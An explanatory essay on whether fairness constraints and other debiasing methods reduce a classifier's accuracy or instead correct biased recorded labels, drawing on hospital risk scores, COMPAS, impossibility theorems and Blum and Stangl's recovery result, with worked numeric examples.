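# Does debiasing a model distort its accuracy or correct biased labels?

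## What does it mean for a model to be accurate, biased or debiased?

Hospitals, banks and courts use statistical models to estimate how sick a patient will become, whether a borrower will repay, or how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Developers fit these models to recorded outcomes from past cases, such as medical bills or arrests. Debiasing means changing the data, the prediction target, the training or the decision thresholds to reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people. Debiasing often lowers the model's score on the standard test, but the drop is hard to interpret because the test normally uses the same kind of recorded outcome as the training, and that record can be wrong.

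A hospital case shows the disagreement. Many US health systems use risk scores to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that scored patients by their predicted medical spending. They then trained their own models on one hospital's data. One model predicted total costs, and another predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. Neither used race as an input. Among patients held back for testing, the 3% whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness model's top 3%. Measured by spending, the illness model was about a quarter worse. But its top 3% had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model's top 3%. The illness model's top group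 was also 26.7% Black, compared with 14.1% for the cost model's.

Someone who wants to forecast spending sees a loss of accuracy here, while someone who wants the programme to reach the sickest patients thinks the test measured the wrong thing. Neither disputes the numbers. The first view is reasonable because, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, the programme is partly meant to save money.

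### True outcomes and recorded labels

The true outcome is whatever the user of a model wants to know, such as how sick a patient is. The recorded label is the outcome in the data, on which developers train the model and usually test it. When a recorded label stands in for a true outcome that nobody observed, it is a proxy, as medical spending is for medical need. Write T for the true outcome, L for the recorded label and D for the model's yes-or-no prediction, and there are two accuracies:

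- recorded accuracy = Pr(D = L), the share of predictions that match the recorded label
- true accuracy = Pr(D = T), the share of predictions that match the true outcome

A published accuracy figure is normally the first of these. (The hospital figures are a close relative: they count how much cost or illness the top-ranked patients account for.)

A model's recorded accuracy, measured against the labels in the data, can differ from its true accuracy. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are split evenly between groups A and B, and 200 in each group are truly sick. The record lists all 200 of A's sick patients as sick but only 150 of B's, and it has no other errors. A model that got every patient right would have a recorded accuracy of 95%, because the record wrongly lists 50 sick patients as healthy. A model that copied the record, mistakes included, would have a recorded accuracy of 100%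 but a true accuracy of 95%.

### Four faults in data

The missing 50 patients are an example of label bias, which is error in the recorded label that differs systematically between people, for example by group or neighbourhood. *Label Bias, Label Shift* (Brown and Dai, 2020) gives the example of a disease that doctors fail to diagnose in some of the women who have it. Arrests can be biased in the same way when they are used as a record of crime.

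Selective labels are a different problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so its data contain no outcomes for the applicants it turned away, though every label it does have may be correct. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) represents this with an indicator that equals 1 when the outcome is observed and 0 otherwise. The data contain the product of this indicator and the true outcome, so an unobserved outcome is recorded as 0 whatever the person would have done.

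A model's inputs, called features, can also be flawed. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites research finding that questions on the verbal part of the SAT, the US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students. If so, the score is a poorer measure of ability for those students, even when the outcome being predicted, such as graduation, is recorded without error.

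Under-representation means that the training data contain too few people from one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, cite commercial image programs that had trouble classifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because popular face datasets contain few dark-skinned faces. People outside the field probably think of this fault first, and it may get more attention than it deserves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately damaged the training data of seven datasets, sometimes by removing members of the disadvantaged group (up to all of them) and sometimes by flipping that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people produced less discrimination than the literature had led them to expect, and label bias combined with features that reveal group membership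 could produce far more. However, they left the test data unchanged and relied on the datasets' own labels, which for the criminal-justice dataset means taking recorded reoffending as the truth.

### Random and systematic error

Some label errors don't change which model scores higher. Suppose clerks mistype 5% of labels at random, regardless of who the person is or what any model predicts. A model with true accuracy a then has recorded accuracy 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a. A perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Both scores are lower than the true accuracy, but the better model still scores higher. Systematic errors can reverse the order, as they did for the two models of the 1,000 patients.

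In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a human annotator's label as a measurement, equal to a true value plus an error, and split the error into three parts. The first comes from the item, because an ambiguous claim misleads even careful people. The second comes from the annotator, who may lack medical knowledge and so get the same medical claim wrong every time. The third is the slip of a tired person who would answer correctly tomorrow. Only the third is random, like a clerk's typing mistakes, but Chew and colleagues complain that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement between annotators as noise. An annotator's consistent mistakes become label bias when they fall more heavily on one group than another.

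The difference between random label noise and label bias matters for training as well as testing. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that if the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, giving a model more information will generally still improve its predictions of the true outcome. This no longer holds under label bias, where extra information can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites similar findings from earlier work on models that mark out regions of an image, where random label noise does little damage but even modest label bias does a good deal.

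### Four definitions of equal treatment

G is a person's group, either a or b, and D = 1 means a positive decision, such as a place in the care programme.

Demographic parity requires that each group get positive decisions at the same rate:

Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b)

The outcome does not appear in this formula at all. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages matched. They also pointed out that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ, a base rate being the share of a group that has the outcome. They proposed two conditions that do use the outcome. Equal opportunity requires that people with a positive outcome get positive decisions at the same rate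 in each group:

Pr(D = 1 | T = 1, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | T = 1, G = b)

Equalized odds adds the matching condition for people with a negative outcome:

Pr(D = 1 | T = 0, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | T = 0, G = b)

Calibration concerns risk scores. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should have the outcome, and this should hold in each group. For a score S:

Pr(T = 1 | S = s, G = a) = Pr(T = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

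Corbett-Davies and Goel use a weaker form that requires only the first equality. They show that calibration of either kind guarantees little. For example, a bank might want to turn away Black applicants in a city where Black and White residents of the same postal district default equally often and most Black residents live in districts with high default rates. If the bank scores people by district alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories, its scores are calibrated, but it refuses creditworthy people.

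The last three definitions are written here with the true outcome T, but in practice an analyst has L and uses it in place of T. Hardt and colleagues do this openly, calling their target the "true outcome" and assuming that data about it are available. Their best argument for equalized odds, that a perfect predictor always satisfies it, depends on that assumption, which doesn't hold in the example of the 1,000 patients.

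| | Model that matches the true outcome | Model that matches the record |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Positive decisions, group A / group B | 40% / 40% | 40% / 30% |
| Among patients recorded as sick, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Among patients recorded as healthy, A / B | 0% / 14% | 0% / 0% |
| Among truly sick patients, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 75% |
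| Among truly healthy patients, A / B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When checked against the recorded labels, the flawless model fails equalized odds because it gives places to 14% of the B patients recorded as healthy and to none of the A patients recorded as healthy. The model that leaves a quarter of B's sick patients without care passes. Calibration has the same weakness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which, as label bias grew, a predictor stayed calibrated to the biased label for the group in question but became less and less calibrated to the true label.

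### Kinds of debiasing

The hospital researchers changed the model's target from one recorded outcome to another that was closer to the programme's purpose. They did not refer to groups anywhere in the training procedure.

Relabelling and reweighting keep the target and alter the training data. Relabelling changes individual labels that somebody believes are wrong. Reweighting leaves the labels as they are and changes how much each case counts. A common formula takes the number of cases expected in each combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and divides it by the actual number. In the invented example, 350 of the 1,000 patients are recorded as sick, so the expected number is 175 in each group. Each patient recorded as sick gets a weight of 175/150, about 1.17, in B and 175/200, or 0.875, in A. The weighted sickness rate is then 35% in both groups. The true rate is 40% in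 both, so reweighting has removed the gap but left the rates too low.

Developers can also add or remove features. Removing race or sex alone achieves little because, as Hardt and colleagues note, other features usually encode it. Adding a group feature can be fairer. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, in Broward County, Florida. According to the records, fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A score calculated without sex therefore overstates women's risk of reoffending. Including sex as a feature corrects this and should make the model more accurate, provided the records are about equally good for men and women.

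Developers can also debias a model during training by imposing a fairness constraint, which is a condition on the model's decisions across groups, such as demographic parity. They search for the model with the smallest error among those that meet the constraint, and they nearly always measure error against the recorded label.

Setting thresholds by group happens after training and doesn't change the model. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do it with the least loss. Equal opportunity requires only a separate cut-off score for each group. Equalized odds may also require some randomness, so that two people with the same score and group can get different decisions. If the model gives only a yes or a no, the adjustment is defined by four probabilities, which are the chances of a final yes for each combination of group and original answer.

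No single verdict on "debiasing" can cover all of these. Adding sex to a risk score gives the model true information that it lacked. Setting a different threshold for each group changes the decisions some people receive without adding information. Relabelling improves the data if the new labels are right and corrupts them if they are wrong. Measured accuracy also drops for different reasons. The hospital's illness model scored worse on costs because it was built to predict illness instead, while a constrained model scores worse because the developer has ruled out the model that fitted the record best.

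### Two assumptions about recorded gaps

Whether such a drop is a loss depends on how L relates to T, and T is often unobserved. Friedler and colleagues argued that methods for fair decisions therefore assume some relation between the two, usually without stating it. They distinguished a "construct space", which holds the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from an "observed space", which holds the measurements. For instance, a college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score.

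Their first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements show people as they are, up to a small error. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any sizeable gap in the measurements comes from faulty measurement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) simplifies both by dropping the allowance for small errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, the exact versions are L = T and Pr(T = 1 | G = a) = Pr(T = 1 | G = b). *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the exact versions cannot both hold where recorded outcomes differ between groups.

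Under the first assumption, recorded accuracy is true accuracy, so a model that loses recorded accuracy also loses true accuracy. Under the second, the recorded gap between groups is an error that a good model should not reproduce. Friedler and colleagues prove that, if the second assumption holds, methods that treat groups alike avoid discrimination as they define it. Both assumptions are claims about the world, and either can be false in a given case. Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading of the second assumption, in which groups do differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, perhaps because the difference comes from bad schools. This may be a good policy, but it is not evidence that any label is wrong.

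Both assumptions can be false at once, because measurements can be biased even when the groups really differ. A method that forces equal results then disadvantages whichever group truly does better on the task, as Friedler and colleagues warn. According to Brown and Dai, most research on label bias assumes that the true base rates are equal, which excludes this possibility.

Both assumptions fail in the hospital data. Spending misrepresented how ill patients were, because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The groups also differed in health, with Black patients averaging 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20. Demographic parity would have made things worse for Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 14.1% of the cost model's top group, so equal enrolment rates would have reduced their share of places, whereas the model trained on illness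 put it at 26.7%.

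## When the labels are right, how much accuracy does a fairness constraint cost?

When the record is correct (L = T), any accuracy a model loses under a fairness constraint is a real loss. The model can make anywhere from no extra mistakes to one for every five people in a group, depending largely on which constraint the developer picks.

### The most accurate rule

Among people who share the same features x, such as age, income and payment history, let p(x) = Pr(T = 1 | x) be the share who have the outcome. A model that uses only these features cannot distinguish between these people. Predicting yes for all of them is correct for a share p(x), and predicting no is correct for a share 1 − p(x), so yes is the better prediction when p(x) is above one half and no is better when it is below. Applying this rule to every x gives the highest accuracy the features allow. Its error rate, called the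 Bayes error, is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), averaged over everyone.

If a constraint forces the opposite prediction for someone, the expected loss of accuracy is the difference between the two shares, |2p(x) − 1|. That is 0.8 of a correct answer for a person with a 90% chance of the outcome, and 0.1 for a person with a 55% chance. The loss is never negative, so a constraint that changes the rule cannot raise accuracy on the same population. It leaves accuracy unchanged only if everyone affected had exactly even odds.

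The cheapest people to reclassify are those near even odds, so the best constrained rule still uses cut-offs but moves them. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the formula for demographic parity. For a group that makes up a share π of the population, the best cut-off is

1/2 + λ/(2π) in one group and 1/2 − λ/(2π) in the other

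where λ gets larger as the permitted gap between the groups gets smaller. The smaller group's cut-off moves further, because each changed decision shifts a small group's rate by more.

All this applies to the best possible rule. A trained model only estimates p(x), sometimes badly, and a constraint can happen to make a bad model more accurate.

### Unequal costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which courts and hospitals rarely want. Suppose a false alarm does harm a and a missed case does harm b. For someone whose probability of being a case is p, the average harm is (1 − p)a from predicting yes and pb from predicting no. Predicting yes is less harmful when p is above a/(a + b), which equals one half only if a and b are equal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful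 as wrongly flagging someone. Those ratios put the cut-off between about 6% and 28%.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied this reasoning to defendants awaiting trial. Here D = 1 means detention, so the "positive" decision is the unwelcome one. They valued a rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a cost c for each person detained:

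value = E[T·D] − c·E[D] = E[D·(p(x) − c)]

The second form follows because a judge knows only p(x) when deciding. Detaining someone adds to the total if their risk is above c and subtracts from it if their risk is below c, so the best rule detains everyone above c and nobody else, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates (the same detention rate in each group among people who would not offend), the best rule generally needs a different cut-off for each group. For example, a court might detain White defendants above a 10% risk and Black defendants only above 20%.

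The problem would remain even if base rates were equal. If two groups have the same average risk but risk varies more in one, more of that group's members can lie above a high cut-off.

To see how large the loss could be, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and White defendants in Broward County. They set T = 1 for anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years. They fitted their own risk model to all the available features except race, and it predicted slightly better than the COMPAS score. For each constraint, they then looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime while satisfying the constraint and detaining 30% of defendants. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model on 70% of the defendants and testing it on the rest.

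| Constraint | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative to the crime expected under a single cut-off, so 9% means nine more crimes for every hundred expected under that cut-off, not for every hundred defendants. But detention rates under the single cut-off were unequal, at 40% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, the rates were 32% and 14%.

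The table measures the loss from a fairness constraint in recorded offences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime, though they expect less bias in arrests for violence than in those for minor offences. If the arrest data are wrong about who commits violent crime, the 9% estimate of the loss from parity is wrong too.

### When base rates differ

For demographic parity there is a floor that no algorithm can get under. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a model satisfies it, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With B for a group's base rate and Err for its error rate:

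Err(a) + Err(b) ≥ |B(a) − B(b)|

A perfect model would give positive decisions to a share B(a) of group a and B(b) of group b. Only mistakes can change these shares, and each mistake changes a group's count of positive decisions by at most one person. So if both groups end up with the same rate R, group a's error rate is at least the distance from R to B(a), and group b's is at least the distance from R to B(b). These two distances add up to at least the gap between B(a) and B(b), so at least one group has an error rate of half that gap or more.

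In an invented example, a model correctly predicts the outcome for each of 1,000 people. Group A has 750 members, 50% of whom have the outcome, and Group B has 250, 30% of whom do. The model gives positive decisions to 50% of A and 30% of B, so it fails demographic parity. A developer could equalize these rates in several ways.

| Common rate of positive decisions | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Overall accuracy |
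|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 (20% of the group) | 95% |
| 40% | 75 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 90% |
| 30% | 150 (20%) | 0 | 85% |

The two error rates add up to 20 points in every row, which is the minimum the bound allows. But overall accuracy also depends on group size, which is not part of the bound. The repair that reduces overall accuracy the least leaves decisions in A unchanged and gives positive decisions to 50 people in B who do not have the outcome. It lowers accuracy by 20 points in B and 5 points overall.

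If the sizes were swapped, making the group with the higher base rate the small one, the way to reach parity with the fewest errors would be to refuse 50 of its members who do have the outcome. A developer who asks only for parity and maximum accuracy gets whichever change adds fewer errors, even if the small group is the one the constraint was meant to help.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds do not reduce accuracy in this example, because a perfect model always satisfies both. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore depends on which fairness constraint is used. With imperfect prediction, equal opportunity usually reduces accuracy too, because a single cut-off rarely finds the same share of positive cases in each group. That loss disappears as prediction approaches perfection, but the loss from demographic parity remains.

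### Calibration against equalized odds

The fairness definitions can also conflict with each other when prediction is imperfect. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can be both calibrated in each group and balanced between groups only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Balance, the counterpart of equalized odds for scores, means that the average score is the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it.

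A few lines of algebra show why. Let u be the average score of people with the outcome and v the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate B, so

B·u + (1 − B)·v = B, which rearranges to v = B·(1 − u + v)

Balance makes u and v the same in both groups. If B differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when 1 − u + v is zero. That makes v zero and u one, so everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

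Chouldechova found a matching result for yes-or-no predictions, and it explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who have the outcome, FPR the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, and FNR the share of people with it whom the model misses. Then

FPR = [B/(1 − B)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups (both figures are invented). The formula then gives a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. To equalize those rates, the court would have to let the PPV or the miss rate differ by race.

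The most accurate rule starts from calibrated probabilities, and a developer who wants equal error rates must usually depart from it by using separate cut-offs for each group or making some decisions at random. These theorems don't show how much accuracy this loses.

### What comparisons of methods have measured

The measured loss of accuracy ranges from serious to almost nothing. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 debiasing methods on eight prediction tasks from five public datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and medical care. The study used seven kinds of model, repeated each run 50 times and scored the results against the recorded labels on 11 performance measures. Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, and fairness improved in only 46%. In 25% of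 cases both got worse.

In the cases behind that last figure, where both accuracy and fairness fell, the loss comes from the method, because nothing in the theory requires giving up accuracy for less fairness. Chen and colleagues counted 42% of cases as large falls, but they measured size relative to the variation between repeated runs, so a fall of a fraction of a point can count as large when the runs agree closely.

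By contrast, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found that a fairness constraint changed accuracy very little in four settings: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, school drop-out in El Salvador, and teachers' requests on a crowdfunding site. Each programme could reach only a fixed number of cases, such as 500 people in Kansas, so the study measured precision, the share of selected cases that had the outcome. It set a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme would find the same share of positive cases in each (equal opportunity), and tested the cut-offs on later data. Before the adjustment, the share of positive cases found was 50% higher in one group than the other in Kansas, and the disparity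 was as much as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss was so small. First, when there are few places, the cut-off score is high and positive cases are common on both sides of it, so small shifts are enough to close the gap. Second, the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. Swapping people with similar chances of the outcome reduces precision only slightly. If a programme replaces 50 of its 500 people, removing some with a 52% chance of the outcome and adding others with a 48% chance, the expected loss is two correct selections, or 0.4 percentage points of precision. In Broward County, by contrast, demographic parity replaced 17% of the detainees, and the people swapped cannot all have had similar risks if violent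 crime rose by 9%.

Rodolfa and colleagues did not establish either reason. They expected a fairness constraint to reduce accuracy more in programmes with more places, but when they varied the number of places in Kansas, precision stayed essentially the same at every size they tried.

The two studies also differ in how they debiased their models. Rodolfa and colleagues searched a wide range of models, chose good ones on held-out data and then adjusted only the cut-offs. Chen and colleagues ran a variety of methods on standard models, several with default settings, and some of the methods rewrite the training data or alter features. Much of the accuracy loss they recorded probably came from those methods, and a careful developer could avoid it. Still, Rodolfa and colleagues studied only four programmes with scarce places and used one fairness definition, so their results cannot show that fairness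 constraints generally reduce accuracy only slightly.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared debiasing methods on image models and on models that combine images with text. Well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat the specialised methods, and no single method did best on every dataset. Data augmentation, which adds variety to the training data, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. These gains are compatible with the cut-off argument, because a model that has not reached the most accurate rule still has room to improve on both.

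To tell how much accuracy is lost to a fairness constraint and how much to a method's shortcomings, one needs to know the best result any method could get. Sharma and colleagues estimate this from each person's probability of the outcome and group membership, without using the features. They choose a value of λ, find the cut-offs it implies, and calculate the resulting error rate and gap between groups. Repeating this for other values of λ gives a curve of the lowest possible error at each level of unfairness.

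Sharma and colleagues drew the curves for synthetic data, for images that many people had labelled, and for US census records on income. Most existing methods had more error than the estimated minimum. Many stayed above the Bayes error even when the constraint was too loose to require any change, so part of the error that seems to come from the fairness constraint was there already. One method fell below the curve, which they attribute to its optimising a different bound. For the census data, they took the probabilities from a model fitted to the recorded incomes, so the accuracy of that curve depends on both the model and the records.

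An institution that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to get close to such a curve. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six adjustments on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, without changing the underlying model that predicted which students would finish. The adjustments moved errors from some groups to others without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the implementation used group size to decide who was disadvantaged.

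### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap between groups by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" for harm to the better-off group that does nothing to help the other. They imagine a lung cancer model that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in White patients. The developer can first flag more Black patients, which finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become too many, the developer can close it only by flagging fewer White patients, which misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

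Equal opportunity permits this because it requires the two groups' rates to match but does not set the level, so a developer can choose the level that gives the highest accuracy. Reversing low-confidence predictions in both groups lowers accuracy only slightly, whereas raising the worse-served group all the way to the other group's rate means reversing high-confidence predictions. The most accurate solution therefore tends to set both groups' rates somewhere between their original rates. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. They complain that the usual reports give only the gap between groups, so a reader can't see that anyone lost.

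How often the worse-off group gains seems to depend on the kind of data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tasks with tabular data (rows of recorded facts about people) and found that gains for disadvantaged groups came with losses for advantaged ones. They contrast this with earlier studies of image and text models, in which debiasing left disadvantaged groups no better off and sometimes made every group worse off. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting cut-offs to meet equalized odds similarly lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex.

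It can happen outside the laboratory too. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. It reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found a related effect in simulations. When competition for men's and women's attention differed strongly, the platform's best way to satisfy the fairness rule was to show men fewer important ads and women no more than before. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of ads constant prevented this.

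Some losses to the better-off group are unavoidable. If a programme has only 500 places, giving one group an extra place takes one from another, and whether that is right depends on who needs the places. For models without a fixed quota, such as those that detect cancer, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard, such as finding at least a given share of cancers in every group. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler change, applying a leading debiasing method only to the disadvantaged groups. These groups still gained, without losses to the advantaged groups, and overall performance was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone. The share of people who received a favourable decision was one percentage point higher on average.

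## When the labels are biased, can a fairness constraint make a model more accurate?

When the recorded labels are biased, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate about true outcomes, even though its accuracy measured against those labels falls. Training selects the model that best fits the labels. If the labels are wrong about one group, that model will probably be wrong about the group too, and a fairness constraint can exclude it. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that under one simple kind of bias, the best-fitting model among those that satisfy the constraint is also the most accurate about true outcomes.

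### The theorem

Blum and Stangl consider a population in which the data about group A are correct and the data about group B, a share r of the population, are biased. Each group has a best rule, the most accurate one that the features allow. A person's true outcome differs from the rule's prediction with probability η, which is below one half and does not depend on anything else about the person. The two groups can have different best rules, but Blum and Stangl assume that the rules predict a positive outcome for the same share of each group and that η is the same in both, so the groups have equal base rates.

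Bias enters B's data in two ways. First, the data omits some members of B: those with a positive true outcome stay in with probability β₊, and those with a negative one with probability β₋. Second, each remaining positive is recorded as a negative with probability ν, as could happen if a prejudiced manager marked down good applicants from B. True negatives are never recorded as positives.

The developer sees only these data. Among the rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels, the developer picks the one with the fewest recorded errors. The theorem is that this procedure finds the best true rule for both groups if

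(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. These two comparisons are enough. Blum and Stangl show that any rule satisfying the constraint can be replaced, without adding recorded errors, by one that lies between the best rule and one of these two extremes. Recorded errors change linearly between the two, so the minimum is at one end.

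In both inequalities, the first term comes from the correct data about A, and the term in square brackets comes from the biased data about B. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups, so a developer who rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which adds many errors in the larger group. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, as long as some of B's positives are still recorded correctly.

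The best rule also has to satisfy the constraint on the biased data, or the developer would never consider it. It does, because the bias removes or relabels B's positives at random. Those still recorded as positive are a random sample of all B's positives, and the rule says yes to the same share of the sample as of the whole. If q is the share of each group to which the rule says yes, its rate among B's recorded positives is

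q(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) / [q(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) + (1 − q)ηβ₊(1 − ν)]

The factor β₊(1 − ν) cancels, which leaves q(1 − η)/[q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η]. That is also the rate in A.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 4,000 people, a quarter belong to group B. The best possible rule predicts a positive outcome for half of each group and is wrong about the true outcome 10% of the time. The data include everyone, but half of the positive outcomes in group B are recorded as negative.

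| | People | True positives | Recorded positives | Recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, best rule says yes | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 150 |
| A, best rule says no | 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 1,350 |
| B, best rule says yes | 500 | 450 | 225 | 275 |
| B, best rule says no | 500 | 50 | 25 | 475 |

Without a constraint, the trained model rejects everyone in B, because even among the 500 people in B who should get a yes, recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives by 275 to 225. It makes 300 recorded errors in A and 250 in B, or 550 out of 4,000, so its recorded accuracy is 86.25%. But B really has 500 positives, and the model rejects them all, so it makes 300 + 500 = 800 true errors and its true accuracy is 80%.

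The model also fails equal opportunity on the recorded labels, since it predicts yes for 1,350 of A's 1,500 recorded positives (90%) and for none of B's 250. The best rule passes because it predicts yes for 90% of recorded positives in both groups, which is 225 of the 250 in B. It makes 300 recorded errors in A and 300 in B (275 false positives and 25 false negatives), for a recorded accuracy of 85%. It makes 300 true errors in A and 100 in B, for a true accuracy of 90%.

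Rejecting everyone would also satisfy the constraint, but it would produce 1,750 recorded errors, and accepting everyone would produce 2,250. The two inequalities come to 0.575 and 0.825, so both hold.

A developer who tests on the recorded labels would report that the constraint reduced accuracy by 1.25 points, when it had in fact raised true accuracy by 10. (The same record could also come from a population in which the labels are right and B has half as many positives, and then the 1.25 points would be a real loss.)

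In this example, the constraint only makes a difference if the mislabelling is severe. If only 40% of B's positives were mislabelled, the 500 people who should get a yes would include 270 recorded positives and 230 recorded negatives. Most would still be recorded as positive, so training would find the best rule without the constraint. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, which becomes a problem when nearly all the positives are mislabelled. If 99% of B's positives were mislabelled, only five recorded positives would remain, too few to estimate a rate.

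### Constraints that use the wrong labels

Equalized odds does not work here, because it also requires equal acceptance rates among people recorded as negative, and B's recorded negatives include mislabelled positives. The best rule accepts 275 of B's 750 recorded negatives (37%) and 150 of A's 1,500 (10%), so it violates equalized odds. Blum and Stangl show that any amount of this mislabelling has the same effect.

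To satisfy equalized odds with the fewest recorded errors, the developer in the example would use the right rule in B and make A's decisions worse until the two groups' recorded error rates matched. The developer would then accept 30% of the people in A who should be rejected and reject 3% of those who should be accepted.

| Constraint, checked on recorded labels | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
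|---|---|---|
| None | 86.25% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 85% | 90% |
| Equalized odds | 75% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | 85% | 90% |

The last row appears to contradict Blum and Stangl's conclusion that demographic parity is inadequate under all their kinds of bias, but their demonstration concerns people missing from the data. Suppose features predict outcomes perfectly, half of each group is positive, and half of B's positives are missing. The best rule then accepts half of A but only a third of the people left in B, which violates demographic parity. Mislabelling alone removes nobody, so the best rule still accepts half of each group. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later derived the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. When mislabelling is the only fault, these reduce to the same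 inequalities as for equal opportunity.

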